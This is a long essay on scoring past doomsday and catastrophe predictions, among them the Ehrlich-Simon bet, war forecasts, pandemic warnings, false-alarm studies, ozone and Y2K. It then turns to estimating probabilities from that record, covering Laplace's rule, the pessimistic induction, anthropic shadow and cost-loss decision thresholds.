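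There is also a dispute about whether the bet tested scarcity at all. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, argues that a price reflects how scarce a resource is relative to others, not how much of it is left. He concludes that Simon was lucky and that neither man was skilled. In any case, metal prices have little to do with whether a billion people starve. Ehrlich's famine forecast was wrong, and it would have been just as wrong if he had won the bet.

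### Forecasts of world war

Mueller quotes six forecasts of catastrophic war, none of which has a date or a numerical probability. They can still be scored, some more firmly than others:

- A British prime minister said after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. The next war came and killed tens of millions of people, but European civilisation survived it. False, though he was right to fear the war.
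- H. G. Wells wrote that the end of "everything we call life" was close and unavoidable. False.
- The American diplomat Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union as certain as anything in the world. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without one. False.
- The historian Arnold Toynbee saw wars growing steadily worse and said that the Second World War was not the climax. He gave no deadline, so the claim is strictly undecided, although more than eighty years have passed.
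- The political scientist Hans Morgenthau said in 1979 that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent, because the international system was too unstable to last. The Cold War ended peacefully about ten years later. False.
- Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, a best-seller of 1982, held that people would soon have to choose between extinction and abolishing nuclear weapons. More than forty years later, they have done neither. False, on any ordinary reading of "soon".

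Of the six warnings, five were false and one is undecided. This is strong evidence against people who are sure that a great war is coming, as Morgenthau was, and Mueller is right to use it against them. It is much weaker evidence about how dangerous the period was. Suppose someone in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, had put the chance of nuclear war at 1% a year. If that was correct, the world still had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one, so the record hardly counts against a moderate fear.

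Mueller also chose these quotations because their predictions failed. He doesn't say how many people expected the Second World War, and their forecasts would belong in any complete list of war forecasts.

### Warnings that were right

Asbestos and leaded petrol are the standard examples of sound warnings that people ignored. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust harmed workers, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Senior public health scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925. The industry then kept a near-monopoly on research into its own product until the 1970s, so regulators depended on its evidence, as David Gee recounts in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*

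Gee counts only five precautionary actions among the 34 case studies in the agency's two volumes. Regulators sometimes reacted quickly once there were victims, acting on each of three chemicals after four to seven cases of very rare cancers or reduced sperm counts. All these warnings concerned illness, and although some of the products killed huge numbers of people over the decades, none threatened civilisation. The warnings are evidence against the belief that alarms are usually baseless, but none is an example of a doomsday claim that came true.

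Pandemic warnings are closer in scale to doomsday claims. In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Covid-19 appeared within months. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Someone scoring the warning should therefore count the event as correctly predicted and the death toll as too high, while noting that the board said only that the disease "could" kill that many.

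The CSIS commentary does the opposite. It lists a pundit's 2019 remark about how deadly the next pandemic would be among panics that have all "proven to be wrong". The pundit may have exaggerated the toll, but a reader would not learn from the list that a pandemic followed almost immediately.

Earlier pandemic warnings were less accurate. In 2005, a senior United Nations official said a bird flu pandemic might kill between 5 million and 150 million people, but no such pandemic has come. In 1976, American officials prepared for a major flu epidemic that never arrived. Experts who keep warning of a pandemic will eventually be right, because pandemics recur. Their record supports believing that another will come, but it isn't evidence that they can predict when or how bad it will be.

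### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner made the largest attempt to check false alarms one by one. When editors were preparing the European Environment Agency's first volume, they asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of their 88 cases came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation.

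They then looked up the science on each case. They began with international bodies such as the World Health Organization, turned to national agencies if there was no recent international review, and read the journals if there was neither. Counting the cases in their published list gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests |
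| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that never led to regulation | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, where critics left out waste and cost |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which prevent botulism but can form carcinogens |
| Genuine regulatory false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

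The four genuine false alarms have little in common. In 1977, the United States required warning labels on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism does not apply to people. American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for about twenty years from the late 1960s, although reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a fungal blight to return. The blight did return, but the warning overstated the damage, which was far less than the year before, probably because of the weather.

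The fourth was the swine flu of 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole country before anyone knew whether it would spread. It never did, and the vaccinations had harmful side effects. The officials had reasoned from a track record. As far as they knew, every new strain of flu had caused a major epidemic, and one theory held that large epidemics came every eleven years, with the next due in 1977. Like the record of failed doomsday claims, their short record supported a firm prediction about a case that turned out differently. They also had evidence about the virus itself, because British researchers had infected six volunteers and only four developed symptoms, all of them minor.

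From these results, Hansen and Tickner conclude that regulatory false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), an earlier paper on the same 88 cases, goes further, saying that worries about false alarms are not a reasonable argument against future precautions.

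Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers' criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, the researchers treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements, and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. They could therefore have missed false alarms, so the data don't support so strong a conclusion.

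Whether a warning counts as a false alarm can also depend on which version of it is judged, as the acid rain case shows. A 1996 US government assessment found no known harm to most forests, but found that acid rain had harmed some sensitive spruce and fir forests at high altitude. Hansen and Tickner classified acid rain as a real risk, which is correct if the question is whether it harms any forest. People who remember predictions that forests would die across whole countries may reasonably call those predictions exaggerated.

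Most importantly, the study leaves out scares that no regulator acted on. The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism frightened parents for years, and large studies found no link, but the study doesn't count this scare because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Scares of this kind are what people have in mind when they say that warnings are usually wrong. The 11 unregulated alarms can't all safely be reclassified as false, though, because they include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women before its maker took it off the market.

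The error rate for the same 88 cases varies widely depending on how we treat the doubtful groups. The 4 genuine false alarms are about 5% of all 88 cases. If we keep only the real risks and the genuine false alarms, 4 out of 32 were false, or 12.5%. If we add the unregulated alarms and count them as false, the rate is 15 out of 43, or 35%. If we also count every undecided case as false, it is 47 out of 75, or 63%.

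These figures don't measure how often warnings are wrong, because the cases came from lists of alleged mistakes. The study is better evidence of how far to trust such lists. Even allowing for Cox's criticism, critics had listed asbestos in schools, radon gas and the destruction of the ozone layer as false alarms, so a reader should check any catalogue of scares before counting its entries as failures. Mazur's list remains the better measure because its warnings were not chosen by outcome, and 13 of the 31 (42%) were mistaken.

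### Disasters that people may have averted

Ozone depletion is the clearest candidate for an averted disaster. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Some companies responded early. According to the European Environment Agency chapter, Johnson & Johnson stopped using CFCs in its aerosols in 1977, eight years before scientists announced the ozone hole over Antarctica. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production.

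To score the warning about ozone loss, we have to estimate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. In 2009, a team led by NASA scientists ran a model of the atmosphere in which production of ozone-depleting gases kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and about two-thirds by 2065. The chemistry is well established, and measurements had confirmed the damage before the treaty took effect. The assumption of steady growth is more doubtful, because companies and governments might have cut production later, once the harm became obvious. We can be confident that people averted serious damage, but less confident about how much.

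The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is harder to score. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Estimates of worldwide repair costs ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. When the date arrived, very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax.

There is good evidence that the Y2K fault was real. Engineers could test each machine by setting its clock to the last minute of 1999 and watching what happened. Some faults also went unfixed. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results in tests for Down's syndrome.

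The best evidence against the larger fears comes from countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, which spent far less on repairs than the United States or Britain and had few serious problems. If unrepaired computers were going to bring down power grids and banks, those countries should have suffered most. Defenders of the repairs can fairly reply that much of the software in these countries came from American and other Western firms that had already fixed it, and that some countries had fewer old systems to repair, which may be why they spent little.

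Whether the Y2K warnings were right depends on the claim. The warning that unrepaired programs would fail was true for many programs, and repairs prevented much of the damage. The prediction that civilisation would collapse despite the repairs was false. Nobody knows for certain whether it would have collapsed without any repairs, but the experience of countries that did little makes that unlikely.

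### Which cases people remember

In the same months that Simon won his bet, a pessimist won one. The climate scientist James Hansen had bet a sceptical colleague, Hugh Ellsaesser, $100 that temperatures would rise. According to the environmental writer Donella Meadows, Hansen won within six months, when 1990 was the hottest year on all three measures they had chosen. Ellsaesser attributed the loss to luck, as Ehrlich's defenders did after Simon's win. Hansen's win is almost forgotten, whereas Kiel and colleagues observe that Simon's now appears in most textbooks of environmental economics.

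Averted disasters also make past warnings seem less reliable than they were. People remember the alarm and the uneventful day that followed, but not the repairs, which took place out of sight. Lists of failed warnings therefore include some that succeeded, such as those about the ozone layer.

Other errors have the opposite effect and make past warnings look more reliable than they were. Hardly anyone remembers most of the hundred or so failed dates for the end of the world, or the pundit whose forecast of disaster had no deadline and faded. After a real disaster, reporters find the people who predicted it and make them famous, but few check how many other disasters those people had predicted.

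For warnings about health and the environment, Mazur's 42% is far from the common belief that they are nearly always wrong, which suggests that people remember a larger share as false than actually were. Forgetting past predictions of the end of the world doesn't bias the estimate, because the forgotten ones failed too, though if a prediction of human extinction had come true, no one would have been left to record it.

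The third column of the table below covers whether each verdict is correct, and the last covers whether we can use the cases to estimate how often similar warnings come true.

| Class | Rough count and verdicts | Confidence in the verdicts | Value as a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated religious prophecies | More than 100 dates, all false | Very high | High, for other dates worked out from scripture or visions |
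| Ehrlich's famine forecast of 1970 | 1 false | Very high | None, as a single case |
| Mueller's war forecasts | 5 false, 1 undecided | High | Low, because he chose failures |
| Mazur's technology alarms | 18 true, 13 false | Moderate | Moderate, for health warnings only |
| Hansen and Tickner's alleged false alarms | 28 real, 4 false, 56 in other categories | Moderate for the false ones, lower for the real ones | Very low, because critics chose the cases |
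| Asbestos and leaded petrol | 2 true, heeded decades late | Very high | None, because editors chose neglected warnings |
| Pandemic warnings of 1976, 2005 and 2019 | 1 true but too high on deaths, 1 false, 1 unfulfilled | Moderate | Low, with so few cases |
| Ozone depletion | 1 averted | High | None, as a single case |
| Y2K | Program failures partly averted, collapse despite repairs false, collapse without repairs undecided | Moderate | None, as a single case |

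## From the record to a probability for the next claim

Suppose someone has collected 200 doomsday claims whose deadlines have passed, and none came true. The simplest estimate of the probability that the next claim is true is the share that came true, which is zero. This estimate ignores the size of the record, since it would also be zero after two failures or two million. It also prevents any later evidence from raising the probability, because odds of zero stay at zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio.

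### Laplace's rule and the rule of three

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession gives the probability of a success after *s* successes in *n* trials:

*probability of success next time = (s + 1) / (n + 2)*

Here a success is a catastrophe that happened as predicted. With no successes in 200 trials, the next claim has a probability of 1/202, or about 0.5%, of coming true.

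Laplace started by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Bayes's rule then gives more weight to the rates that make the observed run more probable, and his formula gives the weighted average of the rates. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no record, the formula gives 50%, which is an implausible starting probability for a doomsday claim. After 200 failures, the starting probability matters much less. Someone who started at 1%, as firmly as if they had seen one success in 100 cases, would now give the next claim a probability of 1 in 300.

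The true rate could be higher than either estimate. Statisticians use the rule of three to set a ceiling. If something has never happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. For 200 claims the ceiling is 1.5%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be less than 5%. We would need three million failed claims to bring the ceiling down to one in a million, so anyone who gives a doomsday claim odds that long must be relying on something besides the track record.

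### Copies, mixtures and calendars

Both formulas assume that each claim is a separate test with the same chance of success and that the next claim comes from the same class, but doomsday claims often violate these assumptions.

Many claims copy earlier ones, and an original and its copies amount to a single test. A class may also mix claims that had no chance of coming true with claims that did. The table shows how much copying and mixing could change the probability for the next claim, given the same 200 failures.

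| What the 200 failures consist of | Separate tests | Estimate for the next claim | 95% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 unrelated claims of one kind | 200 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 20 original claims and 180 copies | 20 | 4.5%, if it is a new original | 14% |
| 190 hopeless claims and 10 serious ones | 10 serious | 8.3%, if it is serious | 26% |

If many of the failed claims were copied from one another, the record is weaker evidence about claims from new sources, but it gives more reason to reject further copies. When a preacher announces another date from a calculation that has already failed, a listener can give it a probability below 1/202.

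The average for the mixed class hides the difference between serious and hopeless claims. If one claim in 20 is serious and serious claims have an 8.3% chance, a claim picked at random has a chance of about 0.4%, close to Laplace's figure. That figure is reasonable for a listener who can't tell the groups apart, but a listener who can will see that it is about 20 times too low for a serious claim and too high for a hopeless one. The estimate for serious claims is also much less certain, because some of the 8.3% comes from the high starting probability in Laplace's rule, which has more influence when there are only ten cases.

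We could also count years instead of claims. Suppose the 200 claims appeared at a steady two a year for a century. A hundred years without a catastrophe give a probability of 1/102, or about 1%, that a predicted catastrophe will happen next year. Counting by claim gives about the same answer, since next year's two claims have a probability of about 0.5% each. Now suppose people start making 20 claims a year, and ten more years pass without a catastrophe. The record then has 400 failures, and each new claim has a probability of 1/402. Twenty such claims a year imply a yearly risk of nearly 5%, whereas counting by year gives 1/112, or about 0.9%. The count by claim implies that the world became about five times as dangerous because people made more predictions. The count by year is therefore better for judging how dangerous next year is, and the count by claim is better for judging a typical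 current claim.

A total also doesn't show where the failures came from. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, retells an example from the philosopher Marc Lange about a new member of a ten-person company board. The board has changed 240 times in ten years, so the newcomer expects most of the members to be gone soon. But nine of them may have served the whole ten years while a single seat changed hands 240 times. Similarly, most failed doomsday claims may be of one frequently repeated kind, such as predicted dates for the rapture, while a few longstanding warnings about war or disease account for very few of the failures.

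### The parallel with past scientific theories

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar inference, called the pessimistic induction. Its proponents argue that many past theories made successful predictions and later proved false, so today's successful theories are probably false too. Larry Laudan, its best-known advocate, thought that for every successful past theory we still accept, one could find half a dozen that we now reject.

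Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that the pessimistic induction fails even if Laudan's history is right. As Saatsi reports the argument, Laudan took the many successful but false theories as proof that success is a poor test of truth. But if nearly all past theories were false, even a good test would have passed more false theories than true ones. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, illustrate this with a medical test that detects every case of a disease and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 will test positive, but only one will be ill. Anyone who judged the test by the 50 false positives would overlook the 949 healthy people it correctly cleared.

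The same reasoning applies to people who raise alarms. Suppose specialists examine 1,000 possible hazards, of which five could cause a catastrophe. They flag all five, but also about 5% of the harmless ones, or roughly 50. Ten out of every eleven alarms are then false, yet an alarm still raises the probability of danger from 0.5% to about 9%. If 50 of the next 1,000 hazards are real, the same specialists, with the same skill, will raise 50 true alarms and about 48 false ones. A long list of false alarms may therefore mean that the specialists are careless or that real dangers have been rare. If real dangers have been rare, the list is a poor guide to a time when they are common.

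Magnus and Callender compare the problem to pouring half the balls from one urn into another and drawing only from the second. Even if the draws are fair, we can use them to infer the contents of the first urn only if both urns have the same mix. All our expired claims come from the past, so using them to judge a new claim assumes that the mix of true and false claims hasn't changed.

Saatsi objects that Lewis's defence requires a count of theories that were both false and unsuccessful, and nobody can say which theories to include. Grading people who raise alarms presents the same difficulty. To work out how often they wrongly condemn something harmless, we would need to count the harmless things they left alone, such as the trains and electric lights about which Hastings-Woodhouse found no extinction claims. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, defends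 the opposing argument, that science succeeds because its theories are roughly true, against the same charge of ignoring base rates. She replies that the charge assumes someone has picked theories at random from a population, which isn't how that argument works. Warnings don't reach the public at random either, because editors and social media users pass on the most striking ones.

Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, adds that our predecessors' failures count against us only if our situation resembles theirs in the ways that matter. Scientists now have different methods and evidence, so the pessimist has to show that these changes don't matter. Likewise, past doomsday claims count against a new one only if they resemble it in the relevant ways, as the example of the modified virus showed.

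One objection to the pessimistic induction does not carry over so easily to doomsday claims. Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, imagines the detective Hercule Poirot clearing five suspects. Poirot becomes more suspicious of those who remain, rather than concluding that nobody committed the murder, because he knows that one of them must be guilty. The same reasoning applies to rival theories of a phenomenon if one of them must be true, but nothing guarantees that any doomsday claim is true. A believer who is certain that the rapture will come on one of a fixed list of dates can reason like Poirot and grow more confident in the remaining dates with each failure. Ruhmkorff also uses an urn to show how even a small initial doubt can grow. The urn starts with 99 white balls and one red one, and there is a 10% chance that the red ball has already fallen out through a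 hole. After someone has drawn 99 white balls, the chance that the red one was missing all along is 92%.

Magnus and Callender conclude that philosophers should give up "wholesale" arguments about all of science and make "retail" arguments about particular things, such as atoms, for which they can often find the relevant base rates independently. This goes a little too far for doomsday claims. Someone who knows only what kind of claim they are facing has only the record of that kind to use, and a rough estimate from that record is better than none.

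### A true extinction claim leaves nobody to record it

Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so anyone counting such predictions will find that none has come true, whether the world is safe or dangerous. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

If humanity faces the same chance *h* of extinction every year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

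| Yearly chance of extinction | Chance of surviving a century | Chance of extinction in the following decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% |
| 1% | 37% | 10% |
| 3% | 5% | 26% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 40% |

At face value, a century of survival is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5% and almost no evidence against 0.1%. But only survivors can make this calculation. If we treat our survival as given, its probability is 100% whatever the yearly risk, so it is no evidence about the size of that risk.

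Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this effect makes us underestimate the chance of natural disasters that could have prevented our existence, such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. In their example, an eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a given million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive on only 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with people, of which 50, or one in 11, have had an eruption. The true chance is 5.5 times as high as the survivors' records suggest. As an eruption's chance of killing everyone approaches 100%, this ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record should give us no confidence about events certain to destroy humanity.

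Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument ignores long survival, which is itself evidence against frequent disasters. Suppose the record covers 110 periods and contains ten eruptions, all of which people survived. Among planets that lasted that long, such a record favours a 50% chance of eruption per period over a one-in-11 chance by about 800,000 to one. But a planet with the higher chance had less than one chance in 10²⁸ of lasting 110 periods, compared with about one in 12,000 for a planet with the lower chance. Together, the two pieces of evidence strongly favour the lower chance, which matches the frequency in the geological record. Thomas calls the mistake base-rate neglect, the same charge Lewis made against the pessimistic induction.

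The dispute therefore depends on whether people may use their own survival as evidence. Thomas imagines a Martian who faces no such danger and has watched Earth throughout. She could have seen humanity die out, so she can clearly treat its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. A well-informed human knows the same facts about Earth, plus "I am the one on Earth", and Thomas sees no reason why this extra knowledge should affect the estimated rate of eruptions. He admits that his full argument relies on disputed views about how to reason from one's own existence. Still, I find the comparison hard to fault, and I would count survival as evidence because of it.

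Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the shadow but thinks its effect is limited. He estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of between 10 and 100, which still leaves at least millions of years. Researchers can also look for evidence that the shadow doesn't affect, such as the Moon's craters, which remain whether or not anyone on Earth survives. However, scientists can't yet date enough of them precisely. Thomas also describes how the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the frequency of disasters that would destroy whole regions of space. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. Earth formed late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that these disasters happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average.

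For most doomsday claims, the shadow hardly matters. A war or plague that killed a third of humanity would leave billions of people to record that the prediction had come true, just as survivors recorded the Black Death. In Ćirković and colleagues' formula, the true chance is at most 1/*Q* times the apparent one, where *Q* is the chance that humanity survives the event. If *Q* is 90%, that is at most 1.11 times. Suppose 20 of our 200 failed claims predicted total extinction and the rest predicted catastrophes with survivors. Someone who fully accepts the shadow can discard those 20, and the estimate for a survivable catastrophe rises only from 1/202 (0.50%) to 1/182 (0.55%). For total extinction, that person would need evidence other than the list of failed claims.

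### What 200,000 years of survival imply

Such evidence exists for natural dangers, because humans have lived with them for as long as the species has existed. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume a constant yearly risk and ask how high it could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they treat that risk as an almost certain upper limit. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10%, which makes this a tighter but less certain upper limit. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the less certain limit to 1 in 870,000.

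Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether an observation selection effect could have misled them. A species might need a long time to develop science, in which case any species able to do this calculation must have a long past. They modelled in several ways how a species acquires "observerhood", the ability to study its own record. If observerhood arrives by chance in a single step, the 1-in-14,000 ceiling rises by a factor of only about 1.2, even when that step is extremely slow on average. This is because, if extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually early and would see a short past.

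The ceiling fails only if humans almost never become observers early, for instance because it takes a fixed 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks the correction was unnecessary because, in his analysis, the evidence that humans both survived and became observers supports the same ceilings as survival alone. The ceilings also agree with evidence from other species. Mammal species die out at rates of up to about 1.8 per million years, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

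This is a strong reason to doubt claims of imminent natural extinction. For a claim that an unspecified natural disaster will kill everyone next year, the less secure ceiling of 1 in 87,000 is more than 400 times lower than 1 in 202. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 has to explain how modern life has made disease at least 14 times as dangerous to the species as it used to be. Air travel may be part of such an explanation.

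The ceilings don't cover recent human-made dangers, because our ancestors' survival is no evidence about hazards they never faced. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Applying the standard that gave 1 in 87,000 to those 81 years gives a ceiling of about 2.8% a year, roughly 2,500 times as high. The record is too short to rule out a risk of that size, though the actual risk may be far lower, and newer technologies have even shorter records. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of ending in nuclear war. If even one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk in 1962 alone would have been more than four times their highest ceiling. They acknowledge that both inputs are guesses, so the example shows how easily a new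 danger could exceed the natural rate but doesn't measure by how much.

### The starting probability

For a claim picked at random from a class like the one in the example, the record supports a starting probability of about 0.5%. The probability could be several times higher if many of the failed claims were copies of one another, and far lower if the new claim predicts a natural extinction or gives another date from a discredited method.

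The starting probability of 1/202, or odds of 1 to 201, applies only until the listener learns something about the particular claim. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, like the independent confirmation in the earlier example, raises the probability to 3.8%. A second piece of equally strong evidence, if it is independent of the first, raises it to 24%. The claim becomes as likely as not only when the combined likelihood ratio reaches 201, so a sceptic can reasonably demand strong evidence before believing a prediction of doom.

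## Setting the threshold by what each error costs

A sceptic who gives a doomsday claim one chance in 202 is right not to believe it, but may still have reason to act on it. Homeowners who are almost sure their house won't burn down buy fire insurance anyway, because the premium is small and a fire would ruin them. The probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile depends on what it costs and how much harm it would prevent.

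### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple model of this choice, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to work by Ångström in 1922. Suppose a council has to decide whether to grit the roads tonight. Gritting costs *C*. If the council does nothing and ice forms, accidents cost *L*. If *p* is the probability of ice, gritting costs *C* whatever happens, and doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average. Gritting is therefore cheaper when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, which gives the rule:

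*protect when p > C / L*

The fraction *C*/*L* is the cost-loss ratio. In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so a forecast user should act whenever the predicted probability exceeds 10%. Most of the precautions may then prove unnecessary, but the policy will still save money.

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a real signal from background noise, gives a rule in terms of evidence. As Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer set out in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (2011), people who want the best average result should respond when the likelihood ratio of what they observe exceeds this criterion:

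*[V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)] × P(no danger) / P(danger)*

*V* is the value of each outcome, and the two probabilities are those that held before the observation. The top of the first fraction is what a false alarm costs compared with a correct rejection, and the bottom is what a miss costs compared with a hit. In the council's case, the values are:

| | Danger real | Danger not real |
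|---|---|---|
| **Act** | Hit: −*C* | False alarm: −*C* |
| **Do nothing** | Miss: −*L* | Correct rejection: 0 |

With these values, the first fraction becomes *C*/(*L* − *C*). By Bayes's rule, the evidence meets the criterion exactly when it raises the odds of danger above *C* to (*L* − *C*). Those odds correspond to a probability of *C*/*L*, so the two rules agree. The cost-loss rule gives the probability at which to act, and the criterion gives the strength of evidence needed to reach it.

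### A threshold of 1%

Suppose that acting on a doomsday claim causes a loss of 1,000 and, if the claim is true, averts a loss of 100,000, in any units. The threshold for acting is then 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The example of 200 failed claims gave a starting probability of 1/202, or odds of 1 to 201. To reach the threshold from there, a listener needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 201/99, or about 2.

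Any sign that is twice as common among real dangers as among imaginary ones would be strong enough evidence, and such signs are not hard to find. If independent confirmation put the probability that the claim is true at 3.8%, acting on it would still be the better choice, even though such a claim would be false about 96 times in 100.

The evidence required changes greatly with the cost of the precaution. In each row below, the loss is 100,000 and the starting probability is 1/202.

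| Cost of acting | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50% | 201 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 22 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2 |
| 100 | 0.1% | None, since 1/202 is already above the threshold |

The rule assumes that protection works completely. If the precaution averts only half the loss, the threshold doubles, and if it averts only a hundredth, the threshold rises a hundredfold. A single household can do almost nothing to prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so the same warning may justify action by a government but not by a reader.

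### Looking before deciding

A listener can look into a doomsday claim instead of believing or dismissing it, though arguments about such claims often overlook this option. Suppose looking into it costs 1, the probability of danger is 0.5%, and the other figures are as before.

| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the claim | 0.5% × 100,000 | 500 |
| Act at once | 1,000 | 1,000 |
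| Make a perfect inquiry, then act only if the danger is real | 1 + 0.5% × 1,000 | 6 |
| Make an inquiry that misses half of real dangers | 1 + 0.25% × 1,000 + 0.25% × 100,000 | About 250 |
| Make an inquiry that finds every real danger but wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases | 1 + 0.5% × 1,000 + 4.975% × 1,000 | About 56 |

Critics of alarmism are right that dismissing this claim is better than acting on it at once. But dismissal has twice the expected loss of an inquiry that detects only half of real dangers, provided the inquiry raises no false alarms. An inquiry that sometimes raises a false alarm does much better than one that often misses real dangers, because each false alarm causes a loss of 1,000 and each miss a loss of 100,000.

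An inquiry that would settle for certain whether the claim is true is worth making whenever it costs less than *p* × (*L* − *C*). If *p* is 0.5%, the inquiry is worth up to 495, nearly half the cost of the precaution. If the inquiry costs 1, it is worth making unless *p* is below about 1 in 99,000. Refusing even to inquire therefore requires far more confidence that the claim is false than refusing to act does, and a record of 200 failures doesn't come close to justifying that confidence.

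An inquiry is worth nothing, however, if no result could change the decision. Suppose the most alarming evidence a reader could find has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. It would raise the probability only to about 0.75%, which is below the threshold, so the reader would still dismiss the claim. Someone who can't tell a good virology paper from a bad one therefore has a fair reason to skip the inquiry. A health ministry should still inquire, because it can consult people who are able to judge the papers.

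Now suppose that the claim is a scare about a product, with the same probability of 0.5% but a maximum loss of 100. Dismissing it has an expected loss of 0.5, while investigating it costs at least 1, so dismissal is better however little the precaution costs. Both claims belong to classes with equally bad track records, yet it makes sense to dismiss this one without investigating and to examine the other. Showing that such claims are nearly always false therefore isn't enough to justify dismissing them, because the decision also depends on the possible loss, the cost of acting and the cost of investigating.

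### Smoke detectors, lions and wolves

The same trade-off shaped how animals evolved to react to danger. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, considers someone who hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse uses this to explain why panic, pain, coughing and vomiting so often occur when nothing is seriously wrong, even though these defences are working properly, like a smoke detector that goes off when someone makes toast.

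Nesse adds that 99% of the person's flights will be false alarms, though strictly this is true only of noises exactly at the threshold. Some noises will be much more likely to come from a lion, so the overall share of false alarms will be lower. Nesse also points out that information that better distinguishes lions from other sources of noise allows fewer false alarms with no loss of safety. A person who finds the alarms tiresome would therefore do better to seek such information than to ignore the alarms.

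Error management theory extends the idea from reflexes to judgements about other people. Haselton and Buss (2000) propose in *Error Management Theory* that where one kind of error repeatedly harmed our ancestors more than another, natural selection favoured minds that make the less harmful error more often, even if they make more errors in total. Selection could favour scepticism as well as alarm. Haselton and Buss predicted that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit to a relationship, because an ancestral woman who wrongly trusted a man might have had to raise a child alone. In their survey of 217 students, women agreed more strongly than men did that men avoid commitment (4.52 versus 3.96 on a seven-point scale). The gap fits the prediction but doesn't establish which sex was right about men.

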